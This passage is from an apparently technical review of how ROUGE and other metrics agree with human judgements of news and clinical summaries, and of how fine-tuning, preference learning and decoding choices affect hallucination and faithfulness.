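Hallucinations in the references, shown in the last row of the table, help to explain these low figures. Annotators found them in 76.9% of the references, compared with 73.1% of the best model's summaries. Most of those in the references were extrinsic, like the year 2016 in the Goldsmith example, and Maynez and colleagues presumed them to be true without checking. A summary that includes only information from the article loses ROUGE points for omitting such details. A model can gain points by adding them correctly, but over 90% of the models' extrinsic hallucinations were false.

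ROUGE's agreement with human judgements of faithfulness can look much better on CNN/DailyMail. In *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), three experts rated summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency (faithfulness to the article), fluency and relevance. At system level, τ with consistency was 0.53 for ROUGE-1 and 0.71 for ROUGE-3, which counts sequences of three words. It was only 0.15 for ROUGE-L, which therefore put 57% of pairs of systems in the right order, barely better than guessing. All these scores used 11 references per article, so a shortage of references can't explain ROUGE-L's low figure.

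ROUGE-3's high figure probably reflects copying more than an ability to detect errors. The average length of the passages a model copied from the article, which can be measured without a reference, correlated with consistency at τ = 0.65. Most models in the study copied heavily, and Fabbri and colleagues suggest that this made metrics based on longer word sequences more effective. A model that copies long passages is likely to be more faithful, and also to match more of the reference, because CNN/DailyMail references share much of their wording with the articles. The association between ROUGE-3 and consistency could easily disappear among models that paraphrase.

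The CNN/DailyMail references are themselves flawed. Experts gave them an average of 4.47 for consistency, and only three models scored lower. The experts also rated the references below most models for relevance. One reference, for an article about the footballer Radamel Falcao, ends by inviting readers to click for the latest Manchester United news. The experts treated such material as hallucination because it was not in the article.

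The experts' agreement on these ratings, measured by Krippendorff's α, was 0.41 after the first round. It rose to 0.71 after a second round, in which they re-examined their largest disagreements and could see one another's scores, so the final agreement was not independent.

### Agreement on content

ROUGE agrees with people considerably better when they check how much of the reference's content a summary contains. Bhandari and colleagues built REALSumm, the collection that Song, Su and colleagues later used to test FineSurE. For each of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles, four crowd workers marked which of up to 16 reference facts each summary contained. The summaries came from 25 models, 11 extractive and 14 abstractive. In ranking all 25, ROUGE-2 recall agreed with people significantly better than any other metric tested, including BERTScore. On two older collections, from 2008 and 2009, ROUGE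 had done worse than MoverScore and another metric, so a metric's performance on one collection doesn't reliably predict its performance on another.

Liu, Fabbri and colleagues used smaller facts and more articles in their benchmark, RoSE, which has 500 articles or chats from each of three datasets. The table gives Kendall's τ between ROUGE recall and the share of the reference's facts that people found in each summary.

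| Dataset | Models | ROUGE-1, systems | ROUGE-1, summaries | ROUGE-L, systems | ROUGE-L, summaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNN/DailyMail | 12 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| XSum | 8 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| SAMSum | 8 | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.93 | 0.42 |

A τ of 0.88 means that ROUGE and human judges order 94% of pairs the same way, which is impressive for a metric that only matches words. Agreement on single summaries is much weaker, so even in this favourable setting ROUGE would often give a higher score to the summary of an article that people rated lower. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues suspect that agreement is lowest on XSum because its references have a more complex structure, though the models also differed across the three datasets.

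No version of ROUGE is consistently the best. ROUGE-L agreed with human judgement less well than ROUGE-1 did on SummEval, but better on RoSE's CNN/DailyMail models. A developer who picks a version because it did well in one study could find that it agrees less well with human judgement on other models.

Both REALSumm and RoSE give ROUGE an advantage, because the raters and the metric rely on the same reference. If the reference omits the article's most important point, a summary that includes it gets no credit for it from either. An invented statement doesn't lower the human score, since the raters only look for facts listed from the reference. In both studies the human score also measures recall, which rises with length. These results are good evidence that ROUGE can substitute for counting reference facts by hand, but they don't establish that a model whose summaries contain more of those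 facts writes better summaries.

### The question put to the raters

The table shows ROUGE's system-level τ with SummEval's ratings. It also shows ROUGE's τ with the three kinds of crowd rating that Liu, Fabbri and colleagues used to study the preference for length, and with their fact counts for the same 12 models.

| What people judged | Collection | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
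| Is the summary faithful to the article? | SummEval | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| Does it select the important content? | SummEval | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| How much do you like it, without seeing the article? | RoSE | −0.06 | 0.00 | −0.06 |
| Does it cover the article's important information? | RoSE | −0.21 | −0.15 | −0.21 |
| Does it cover the reference's information? | RoSE | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Which of the reference's facts does it contain? (with length penalty) | RoSE | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

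The RoSE rows cover the same models with the same ROUGE scores and differ only in what the raters were asked. ROUGE-1's agreement with the raters ranges from 0.84 when they compare the summary with the reference to −0.21 when they compare it with the article. With only 12 models, −0.21 is compatible with no relationship, but the gap between 0.84 and −0.21 is far too large to be explained by which models happened to be tested.

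One football article shows how the question can reverse a comparison. The reference says that the Arsenal goalkeeper David Ospina "clattered" Chelsea's Oscar, that Chelsea got no penalty, and that Didier Drogba replaced Oscar at half-time. The summary by BRIO, a model fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail, contains seven of the reference's nine facts. The summary by GPT-3, which had no such fine-tuning, contains three. It instead mentions that Oscar left with a possible concussion and that television pundits thought the collision should have been penalised. Raters who had the article gave GPT-3 an average of 4.00 and BRIO 3.33, while those who had the reference gave BRIO 3.66 and GPT-3 3.33. The pundits' opinion is reasonable to include, but it earns no credit when the reference mentions Drogba's substitution instead.

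The averages over 100 articles show the same reversal:

| Model | Set-up | Rated with the article | Rated with the reference | Share of reference facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | prompted without examples | 3.76 | 2.74 | 0.27 |
| BART | fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail | 3.52 | 2.93 | 0.37 |
| BRIO | fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail | 3.49 | 3.07 | 0.43 |
| T0 | prompted without examples | 3.24 | 2.84 | 0.30 |

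GPT-3 ranks first when raters judge summaries against the article and last when they judge them against the reference. T0, another zero-shot model (one prompted without examples), ranks below BART and BRIO either way, so this reversal doesn't occur with every zero-shot model.

Goyal, Li and Durrett had already reported in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (2022) that people preferred GPT-3's summaries. According to Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, that paper concluded that reference-based metrics cannot reliably evaluate zero-shot summaries. They object that the problem is not specific to zero-shot models. The negative figures in the table come entirely from fine-tuned models, so ROUGE disagrees with raters who judge summaries against the article alone, even when GPT-3 is excluded.

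They conclude that researchers should test reference-based metrics against reference-based judgements. This fairly tests whether ROUGE measures what it is meant to measure. However, a developer usually wants to know whether a summary is useful to someone who needs the article's content, and that reader has no reference to compare it with. The ratings based on the article come closer to measuring this, but they closely followed raters' general preference for longer summaries, so ROUGE's disagreement with them is partly due to a flaw in the ratings.

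Human-written summaries came first in the 2026 comparison by Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, so the low ratings for CNN/DailyMail's references also don't mean that people write worse summaries than models. Those references are only bullet points joined together.

### Models of similar quality

A collection such as REALSumm contains both good and poor models, and telling them apart raises a metric's correlation with human judgement. Researchers rarely need a metric to do that. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, surveyed conference papers and found that the average reported improvement on CNN/DailyMail was 0.5 ROUGE-1 points. They then recalculated system-level τ using only pairs of models within 0.5 points of each other.

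| Collection | What people judged | All pairs | Pairs within 0.5 ROUGE points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SummEval | relevance | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| REALSumm | facts from the reference | 0.73 | 0.00 |

For score differences of the size that papers usually report, ROUGE agreed with people about as often as chance would. BERTScore also did worse on close pairs, with a τ of 0.42 on the fifth of SummEval pairs with the closest BERTScores, compared with 0.77 on all pairs.

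The near-zero figures rest on little data, as Deutsch and colleagues acknowledge. Only about a fifth of SummEval's pairs, roughly 24, were within 0.5 points. The human rankings are also unstable. When the researchers drew two random sets of 100 rated articles, the human rankings of the models from the two sets had a τ of only about 0.80 to 0.85. ROUGE rankings based on the whole test set of 11,490 articles hardly changed between draws. If people's ratings can't reliably separate two close models, even a perfect metric would seem to agree with them only by chance.

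Liu, Fabbri and colleagues estimated how often a human study would detect a real difference between two models. If the models were one to two ROUGE-1 recall points apart, a study with 100 articles had about a 20% chance of finding a significant difference, and one with 500 articles about a 50% chance. Human studies of summarisation typically use 50 to 100 articles, which gives an 80% chance only if the gap exceeds five points.

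The results on their own 500 articles are somewhat clearer for close models. They sorted the 66 pairs of CNN/DailyMail models into six equal groups by how much the two models differed in the share of reference facts their summaries included. Among the 11 closest pairs, ROUGE-1 recall agreed with people on the order of six and ROUGE-L on eight. Both agreed with people on every pair in the four groups with the largest differences. ROUGE-L may therefore be somewhat useful for comparing close models, but eight out of 11 could be luck.

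ROUGE's agreement with human judgement also depends on the type of model. Bhandari and colleagues narrowed their comparison to the models that people had rated highest. When this group mixed extractive and abstractive models, every metric agreed less with human ratings, and some correlations became negative. ROUGE-2 stayed highly correlated with the ratings when all the models were abstractive. They did not test these differences for significance because so few models were left. A plausible reason for the lower agreement is that copying and paraphrasing affect word overlap differently, so the same ROUGE score can reflect different amounts of content.

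A lead of half a ROUGE point between two versions of one model is therefore almost no evidence that people would notice a difference. Deutsch and colleagues still expect steady ROUGE gains over many papers to lead to better models on average, even if many individual gains are not real. They are also not surprised that ROUGE ranks models correctly when the gaps are five to ten points.

### A large gap in the wrong direction

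*Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization* (Wang, Wang and Xu, August 2026) contains an exception. The researchers used an existing model, without fine-tuning it, to write 12 summaries of each article, and pooled the sentences. They gave each sentence a score that combined its relevance to the article, measured by word overlap, with its support in the article, measured by MiniCheck. A selection program then built a summary from a few high-scoring sentences that did not repeat one another, and put them in the order of the matching passages in the article.

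The table compares these selected summaries with the same models' ordinary ones on CNN/DailyMail. The last column comes from 100 blind comparisons, 50 for each model.

| Model | Summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | MiniCheck | AlignScore | FaithLens | Times preferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BART | ordinary | 44.1 | 30.7 | 95.0 | 91.6 | 98.0 | 12 |
| BART | selected | 39.2 | 26.2 | 97.7 | 94.6 | 99.6 | 32 |
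| Llama 3.1 (8B) | ordinary | 39.0 | 24.2 | 76.0 | 75.1 | 99.1 | 14 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | selected | 26.4 | 16.4 | 87.6 | 79.6 | 98.9 | 29 |

People preferred the selected summary 61 times and the ordinary one 26 times. They called ten pairs equal and were unsure about three. If raters had no preference, a split this uneven among 87 independent choices would occur less than once in a thousand times. Yet ROUGE-1 fell by 4.9 points for BART and by 12.6 for Llama, so anyone choosing by ROUGE would have rejected the preferred method for both models. Both drops are far larger than the differences that papers usually report.

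On five-point scales, raters gave the selected summaries 4.47 for consistency with the article and the ordinary ones 4.03. The selected summaries also scored 0.6 to 0.9 points higher for relevance, clarity and conciseness. They scored slightly lower for coherence (4.36 against 4.42), which is understandable for text assembled from different drafts.

This evidence has several weaknesses:

- The raters were 20 undergraduates who judged five pairs each. Only one person judged each pair, so nobody can calculate how far raters agreed.
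- MiniCheck helped to choose the sentences, so its higher scores are partly a result of selecting for them. AlignScore and FaithLens took no part in the selection, but they may share some of MiniCheck's errors. FaithLens showed no significant change for Llama.
- When both kinds of BART summary had the same number of sentences, the selected ones were 8 to 32 words longer on average. Raters' usual preference for length could account for some of their lead, although they also rated the selected summaries as more concise.
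- The raters saw the reference summary alongside the article. This makes the result more striking, if anything, because the ordinary summaries were on average closer to the references.

Selection lowered ROUGE on average, but not for every article. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, about a British court ruling on intercepted calls between a Libyan dissident and his lawyers, selection raised a version of ROUGE-L from 25.7 to 41.9. The selected summary happened to include the dissident's allegation of kidnapping and torture, as the reference did, while Llama's ordinary summary included a sentence on compensation.

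Maynez and colleagues found a smaller version of the same trade-off in 2020. For each XSum article, they used an entailment model to choose among the summaries from their four models. Compared with always using the best model, this raised the share of faithful summaries from 26.9% to 31.5% but lowered ROUGE-L from 31.3 to 28.9.

Large ROUGE gaps were a better guide in the older collections, probably because most of the models in them had learned from the same references. Among such models, a much lower ROUGE score usually meant a worse model. Selecting sentences for their support in the article can lower ROUGE without making the model worse, because ROUGE does not measure that support. Fine-tuning for faithfulness could have the same effect, so even a ten-point gap is hard to interpret when only one of the two models was trained to match the references.

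## Supervised fine-tuning on reference summaries

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce reference summaries, so it should raise ROUGE. The model also learns to predict the marker that ends each reference, which teaches it how long references usually are. If the references follow the same conventions, a model that has learned their vocabulary, phrasing and length will score higher on new articles, even if it is no better at identifying the main points.

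The training loss treats supported and unsupported words alike. In an example from Wan and Bansal (2022), in *FACTPEGASUS*, the XSum reference is "Former Arsenal midfielder Mikel Arteta has taken up a coaching role at Manchester City", but the article gives neither Arteta's first name nor the club. The model cannot learn to find these details in the article. It can learn that a sentence of this kind usually ends with a club, and supply one from its earlier training or by guessing. ROUGE-L rewards this habit:

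| Summary | Words | ROUGE-L F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Former Arsenal midfielder Arteta has taken up a coaching role. | 10 | 20/24 = 0.833 |
| Former Arsenal midfielder Arteta has taken up a coaching role at Liverpool. | 12 | 22/26 = 0.846 |
| Former Arsenal midfielder Arteta has taken up a coaching role at Manchester City. | 13 | 26/27 = 0.963 |

The summary with the wrong club scores higher than the faithful one because "at" matches the reference. An extra word needs only a modest chance of matching to raise the expected F1, so guessing such details can improve the average score even if most of the guesses are wrong.

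### Changing only the references

Most XSum references contain unsupported details, as Maynez and colleagues found. Wan and Bansal tested what happens when a model learns from corrected ones. Their program flagged names, numbers and dates in a reference that had no match in the article. It then replaced them with a similar item from the article ("Arteta" for "Mikel Arteta"), deleted them along with the words that depended on them, or combined the two methods. The same pre-trained model learned from each version:

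| Training references | ROUGE-L | Sentences with an error | FactCC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 33.0 | 59.3% | 24.9 |
| Unsupported items replaced | 32.5 | 55.1% | 25.1 |
| Unsupported items deleted | 30.4 | 39.9% | 35.8 |
| Replaced if possible, otherwise deleted | 31.2 | 39.0% | 33.8 |

Deleting the unsupported items cut the error rate by a third and lowered ROUGE-L by 2.6 points. Both faithfulness measures are automatic, but human judgements showed the same general trend. People judged 40% of summaries by Wan and Bansal's complete system factual, compared with 25% for BART fine-tuned in the usual way, and the two sets of summaries did not differ significantly in how informative people found them.

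Fine-tuning on reference summaries can quickly make a model less faithful. When Wan and Bansal fine-tuned a model on small samples of unchanged XSum references, faithfulness began to fall with only ten examples.

### Discharge instructions

The problem is more serious with medical records. When patients leave hospital, clinicians give them a plain-language account of their stay, which can draw on everything the clinicians know about the patient. A common research dataset pairs these accounts with only one section of the record, the brief hospital course, so many references contain details that are missing from the model's input.

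Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, compared three versions of Llama 3.1 (8B) on this task. They prompted the first without further training, trained the second with SFT on clinicians' instructions, and trained the third with DPO on pairs of the model's own summaries. For each pair, a program flagged unsupported medical terms in a draft, and the model revised it. The revision became the preferred summary and the draft the rejected one. Two clinicians marked each hallucination and rated the summaries from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them.

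| | Prompted only | After SFT | After DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsupported details | 21 | 50 | 7 |
| Contradicted details | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| **All hallucinations** | **29** | **57** | **15** |
| Consistency with the record | 4.08 | 3.03 | 4.40 |
| Coherence | 3.83 | 4.43 | 4.28 |
| Fluency | 4.05 | 4.53 | 4.05 |
| Relevance | 3.23 | 3.03 | 3.90 |

SFT nearly doubled the number of hallucinations, and the whole increase came from unsupported details. Unsupported procedures rose from 2 to 11, medications from 1 to 8 and conditions from 8 to 15. One example of such an error in the annotation guidelines is "You had a filter placed in your vein", for a patient whose record mentions no filter. The number of contradictions hardly changed, so there is little sign that the model became worse at using what is in the record. This is the pattern to expect from a model that has learned to add information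 from outside its source.

The summaries also became more fluent and coherent, which may make the errors harder for a patient to notice. The average of the four ratings fell only slightly, from 3.79 to 3.75, so a single quality score would have hidden the problem.

Seethakantha and colleagues do not report ROUGE, so their study cannot show whether ROUGE would have favoured the SFT model. They also don't say how many summaries the clinicians annotated. It may have been 20, because every average rating is consistent with a multiple of 0.025, as two ratings for each of 20 summaries would produce. If so, SFT raised the average from about 1.5 hallucinations per summary to 2.9. Chance is unlikely to explain an increase this large. The fall to 15 hallucinations after DPO is less certain, partly because the researchers tried two detectors and reported the better result.

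In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024), who created the benchmark, found that fine-tuning Llama 2 on hallucination-free reference summaries reduced its hallucinations from 2.60 to 1.55 per summary while preserving relevant information. They also found that common automatic metrics correlated poorly with faithfulness and quality.

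### A case where both scores rise

Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *TrueBrief*, found no such drawback when they fine-tuned four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model to summarise news. They used GPT-4o to measure faithfulness statement by statement. For DPO, they used the reference as the preferred text and a copy with program-inserted errors as the rejected text.

| Parameters | ROUGE-L: untuned / SFT / DPO | Faithfulness: untuned / SFT / DPO |
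| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 billion | 0.25 / 0.29 / 0.28 | 0.72 / 0.73 / 0.77 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.25 / 0.29 / 0.30 | 0.81 / 0.84 / 0.86 |
| 3 billion | 0.31 / 0.35 / 0.34 | 0.91 / 0.93 / 0.93 |
| 7 billion | 0.31 / 0.35 / 0.35 | 0.95 / 0.96 / 0.96 |

SFT raised both ROUGE-L and faithfulness at every model size. The two measures order SFT and DPO differently only at 0.5 billion parameters, where SFT leads by 0.01 on ROUGE-L and trails by 0.04 on faithfulness. Even this reversal is doubtful, because a fuller table in the same paper gives the SFT model a faithfulness score of 0.75 instead of 0.73, and DPO's 0.77 has a standard deviation of 0.04. At 7 billion parameters, the two methods tie on both measures. DPO also trained the models to prefer the references, so large differences in ROUGE were perhaps unlikely.

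Model size cannot explain why SFT helped in this study and did harm in the clinical one, since Lakara and colleagues' largest model is about as big as the Llama model that the clinicians assessed. Three other differences could matter:

- **The evaluator.** Clinicians counted errors, while GPT-4o's score is a share of statements. GPT-4o may miss some errors that a specialist would catch, but it does respond to hallucinations. On a separate set of summaries labelled by people, its average score was 0.97 for those without hallucinations and 0.81 for those with them.
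- **The choice of checkpoint.** Lakara and colleagues trained for ten passes through the data and kept the version with the highest faithfulness on validation examples. If SFT began to do harm partway through, this procedure would have discarded the damaged versions.
- **The references.** A news summary usually draws on its article, whereas discharge instructions draw on a clinician's wider knowledge of the patient.

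The references are the most likely explanation, because both Wan and Bansal and Hegselmann and colleagues found that faithfulness improved when the training data contained fewer hallucinations. The checkpoint choice probably helped too, and it is easy for a developer to copy. Neither team tested these explanations against each other.

### Why fine-tuned models drift from the source

Besides unsupported references, a model's earlier training can cause unfaithful summaries. Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) argue in *SCOPE* that the word patterns learned in that training interfere with the information in the source. In their example, a patient's record lists "antibiotics" as the treatment for pneumonia, and an unfaithful summary has "amoxicillin" instead. Amoxicillin is commonly prescribed for pneumonia, so it is a likely word here, but the record doesn't name the drug.

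Their method, SCOPE, makes training examples of this kind of interference:

1. Fine-tune a model with SFT on half of the data.
2. For each source in the other half, generate a corrupted summary. At each token, use the fine-tuned model most of the time, but with a fixed probability (usually about one half) use the original model without showing it the source.
3. Train the fine-tuned model with DPO to prefer the reference to the corrupted summary.

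The corrupted summaries are fluent but repeatedly include plausible, unsupported details. If the mixing probability is too low, a corrupted summary resembles its reference so closely that training lowers the probability of both, and the model starts to repeat itself. If the mixing probability is too high, the two are easy to tell apart and the model learns almost nothing new.

The table compares ordinary SFT on all the data with SCOPE. PubMed here is a collection of medical articles, and AlignScore is on a scale from 0 to 100.

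| Model | SAMSum AlignScore | SAMSum ROUGE-L | XSum AlignScore | XSum ROUGE-L | PubMed AlignScore | PubMed ROUGE-L |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 80.7 → 83.7 | 45.2 → 42.2 | 56.3 → 65.1 | 34.9 → 27.6 | 46.9 → 58.2 | 24.6 → 24.0 |
| Llama 2 (13B) | 81.6 → 84.2 | 44.6 → 45.0 | 56.5 → 66.0 | 36.1 → 31.6 | 47.5 → 58.7 | 24.0 → 23.9 |
| Mistral (7B) | 82.6 → 83.7 | 44.2 → 42.7 | 57.2 → 62.2 | 36.3 → 24.6 | 43.6 → 55.4 | 25.1 → 24.0 |

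AlignScore rose in all nine comparisons, and ROUGE-L fell in eight. A developer choosing by ROUGE would therefore have picked ordinary SFT almost every time. The largest drops in ROUGE-L, of 5 to 12 points, occurred on XSum, whose references contain many of the unsupported details that SCOPE discourages. On PubMed, AlignScore rose by 11 to 12 points while ROUGE-L fell by at most about a point.

Another result in the paper supports the idea of interference. Context-aware decoding lowers the probability of words that a model would also predict without the source, without changing the fine-tuned model's weights. With Llama 2 (7B), it raised AlignScore on PubMed from 46.9 to 52.7. On XSum the gain was only 1.3 points, possibly because unsupported details there come more from what the model learned from the references.

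These comparisons include no untuned model, so they don't show that SFT made the models less faithful. AlignScore also favours wording close to the source, so some of the gain may come from copying. When GPT-4 judged the faithfulness of XSum summaries, it preferred SCOPE's in 61% of cases and those of ordinary SFT in 36%. People compared the two methods only on sentences describing tables. They preferred SCOPE in 40% of 125 cases and SFT in 15%, and had no preference in the rest.

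### Clean targets and penalties for single words

SFT can use model-written summaries instead of human-written references. In *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) had four small language models summarise articles and chats from CNN/DailyMail, XSum and SAMSum. GPT-4o then marked the unfaithful words, and the researchers used only the summaries with no marked words for SFT. Song, Yun and colleagues selected summaries in a somewhat similar way for one of their Llama 3 models.

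After this training, Llama 3.1 (8B) had an AlignScore of 0.91 on XSum, and even a model with 1 billion parameters reached 0.86. Llama 2 (7B), which Duong and colleagues trained on XSum's own references, scored 0.56. The gap was much smaller on SAMSum, whose references were written as summaries by linguists, at 0.90 against 0.81. The models and prompts differ between the studies, and model-written summaries may stay closer to the article's wording, which would raise their AlignScore. Still, the XSum gap is so large that the references probably played some part.

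The main experiment concerned the summaries that SFT had left out. A mostly faithful summary may contain only a few wrong words, and Huang and colleagues tried to lower the probability of just those words. In the most stable method, unlikelihood training, the loss is

$$L = \begin{cases} -(1-\varepsilon)\displaystyle\sum_{t}\log p_t & \text{for a faithful summary} \\[2ex] -\varepsilon\displaystyle\sum_{t\in H}\log(1-p_t) & \text{for an unfaithful summary} \end{cases}$$

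where p_t is the probability that the model gives to the summary's t-th token, H is the set of tokens marked as unfaithful, and ε sets the weight of the unfaithful examples. The first line is ordinary SFT. The second approaches zero as the unfaithful tokens become improbable.

A simpler method, gradient ascent, reverses the sign of the SFT loss for the marked tokens, so the second line becomes ε Σ log p_t, which has no lower limit. Cutting a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the loss by 2.30ε, as much as cutting it from 0.1 to 0.01. Under unlikelihood training, the same two steps lower the loss by only 0.009ε and 0.095ε, so suppressing a token that is already rare has little effect on the loss. This probably explains why gradient ascent worked only with ε at about 0.01 and left the model unable to write coherently at higher values, while unlikelihood training still helped at 0.7.

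The third method, task vector negation, trains one copy of the model on faithful summaries and another on unfaithful ones. It then adds part of the first copy's weight changes to the original model and subtracts part of the second's. For Llama 3.1 (8B), unlikelihood training raised AlignScore by 0.013 to 0.018 over SFT on the three datasets, and task vector negation raised it by 0.024 to 0.029. But task vector negation lowered the 1-billion-parameter model's AlignScore on two of the three datasets.

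These gains are much smaller than the difference that cleaner targets appear to make. GPT-4o marked the training data and also supplied one of the evaluation scores, so AlignScore is the more independent evidence. Huang and colleagues did not report ROUGE or ask people to check the summaries.

### Full fine-tuning, adapters and prefixes

If SFT teaches a model its references' faults, training fewer parameters might limit the damage. *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Learning for Generation* (Xu, Patwary and colleagues, 2022) compared three ways of fine-tuning older GPT-style models on XSum. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights. Adapter tuning, which predates LoRA, freezes the model and trains small layers added to it. Prefix tuning also freezes the model, but trains a set of vectors that each layer processes as if they were extra words before the text.

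The table shows the results for a model with 357 million parameters. The last column gives the results of the same XSum-trained models on articles from CNN/DailyMail, a dataset they were not trained on.

| Method | Added or changed parameters | XSum ROUGE-L | XSum FactCC | CNN/DailyMail ROUGE-L |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full fine-tuning | 357 million | 33.8 | 0.232 | 14.0 |
| Adapter | 5 million | 30.1 | 0.239 | 16.5 |
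| Prefix tuning | 5 million | 27.9 | 0.252 | 17.8 |

ROUGE-L and FactCC rank the methods in opposite orders on XSum. The last column suggests why. Full fine-tuning is best on XSum by a wide margin but worst on CNN/DailyMail, so much of its lead must come from XSum's particular style. More XSum training lowered the fully fine-tuned model's CNN/DailyMail score, from 17.1 with 5,000 examples to 14.0 with 200,000.

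The FactCC differences are tiny, though, and the reversal disappears in larger models. At 8.3 billion parameters, FactCC scores were 0.231 for prefix tuning, 0.227 for full fine-tuning and 0.219 for adapters. Xu and colleagues describe the differences in ROUGE between the methods as marginal. Larger models were also generally less faithful after training on XSum, which Xu and colleagues suggest is because they have memorised more facts that they can add to summaries. Parameter count is therefore a poor safeguard against unfaithful summaries in the models that developers use now.

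Recent work on LoRA supports the same conclusion. Lakara et al. and Huang et al. trained only LoRA adapters, and in Lakara et al. this was enough to raise ROUGE-L by about 0.04 at every size. A small adapter can evidently learn much of the references' style, and presumably their errors too.

### The same effect in an advice model

*Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (Hosen, 2025) shows an adapter learning such errors. The study used LoRA to train 0.6% of the parameters of a Mistral model to advise students on studying abroad. The training data were 2,274 conversations written by Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. No one had checked them for accuracy. A later revision of the paper compares the tuned model with the untuned one on 50 new questions, using Gemini's answers as references.

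ROUGE-L rose from 0.194 to 0.213, and BERTScore also rose. But a blinded LLM judge from a different model family preferred the untuned model on 46% of the questions and the fine-tuned one on 18%. Where the judge's accuracy scores for the two models differed, Hosen checked some of the answers against official sources. The fine-tuned model had made four confident factual errors on questions that the untuned model answered correctly. One error was that international students in Australia become eligible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, after six months. They generally do not, and a student who relied on this could breach a visa condition by going without private cover.

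The study concerns factuality, not faithfulness, and its four hand-picked cases are weak evidence of how common the errors are. The origin of the errors is clearer than in most of the summarisation studies, because Hosen found the same kinds of error in the training conversations. One conversation included the claim that students might qualify for Medicare after twelve months. The judge found clear factual errors in 11 of 40 randomly sampled training answers, and in 16 when Hosen included less certain cases.

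## Preference and reinforcement learning

Preference learning and reinforcement learning (RL) can train a model without reference summaries as targets. The model moves towards whatever the reward or preference labels measure. ROUGE can be expected to rise only if the reward includes closeness to the reference, or if the preferred summaries happen to match the references' style.

Suppose a model being trained with GRPO writes summaries A, B and C of the council article as one group. The table shows each summary's advantage (its reward relative to the rest of the group) under four rewards. Training makes summaries with positive advantages more likely.

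| Reward | A (false) | B (faithful, short) | C (faithful, padded) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROUGE-L | +0.99 | −1.37 | +0.38 |
| Faithfulness, by sentence | −1.41 | +0.71 | +0.71 |
| ROUGE-L plus faithfulness | −1.23 | +0.01 | +1.22 |
| Conciseness, from key-facts | −1.22 | +1.22 | 0 |

A ROUGE-L reward reinforces the false summary. Adding faithfulness to the reward corrects this, but it reinforces the padded summary and has little effect on B. Preference labels play the same role in DPO, so a judge that prefers A to B trains the model to write more summaries like A.

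### Human preferences and entailment rewards

Stiennon and colleagues found in 2020 that people judged summaries to be better when the model was trained on a reward learned from human comparisons than when it was trained on ROUGE. For Reddit posts, people also preferred the summaries from the learned reward to the human-written references and to summaries from much larger models trained with supervised fine-tuning alone.

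A preference for one summary over another reflects many qualities, and raters may overlook factual errors. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) therefore used an entailment model's output as the reward in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*. This reward needs no reference summary. They warned that improving consistency could make summaries less informative or more extractive.

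General preference training can make a model less faithful. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) had language models summarise 940 pairs of documents. The documents in each pair differed only in their central claim, which agreed with what models believe in one and contradicted it in the other. After SFT, the 70-billion-parameter version of the open model Tulu 3 was 4.2 percentage points less faithful to the contradicting documents than to the agreeing ones. After DPO on general preference data, the gap was 31.2 points. On documents with false or offensive claims, the share of summaries that silently reversed the claim rose from 6.2% to 46.9%.

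Zahraei and colleagues then rebuilt the preference pairs so that the faithful summary of a contradicting document was the preferred one. Rerunning only the DPO stage cut the gap from 21.6 to 10.7 points. Since the algorithm was the same, the labels must account for much of the problem. A model fine-tuned from an existing chat model may inherit this fault, and ordinary news datasets are unlikely to reveal it.

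### Decoding and the pairs it provides

A decoding method uses a trained model's probabilities to choose tokens. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step. Beam search keeps several of the most probable partial summaries and returns the best complete one. Random sampling draws each token according to its probability, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks unlikely ones.

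Ye and colleagues measured the AlignScore (an entailment model's rating of faithfulness, here out of 100) of four models with each method:

| Model | XSum: beam / greedy / sampling | TL;DR: beam / greedy / sampling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BART | 61.9 / 58.9 / 19.2 | 84.9 / 80.6 / 42.5 |
| GPT-J (6B) | 59.7 / 50.5 / 17.4 | 89.6 / 83.6 / 60.3 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 86.1 / 83.6 / 67.3 | 91.4 / 90.7 / 83.7 |
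| DeepSeek-R1, distilled (7B) | 82.5 / 80.5 / 60.2 | 89.1 / 87.9 / 75.6 |

Switching from beam search to sampling lowers BART's XSum score by 42.7 points, even though the weights stay the same. No fine-tuning method in this section makes that large a difference, so comparing two models is of little use if they used different decoding. The newer models lose less, but Llama's 19-point drop is still large.

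Choi, Chae and colleagues (2024), in *Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback*, used this difference to create training data. They started with a model that had already undergone SFT. For each source, the model generated one summary with beam search and another with random sampling, and they used DPO to train it to prefer the beam-search summary. The pairs needed no labels from people or metrics. On XSum, BART's AlignScore rose from 61.9 to 66.4, while its ROUGE-L fell from 36.4 to 35.8.

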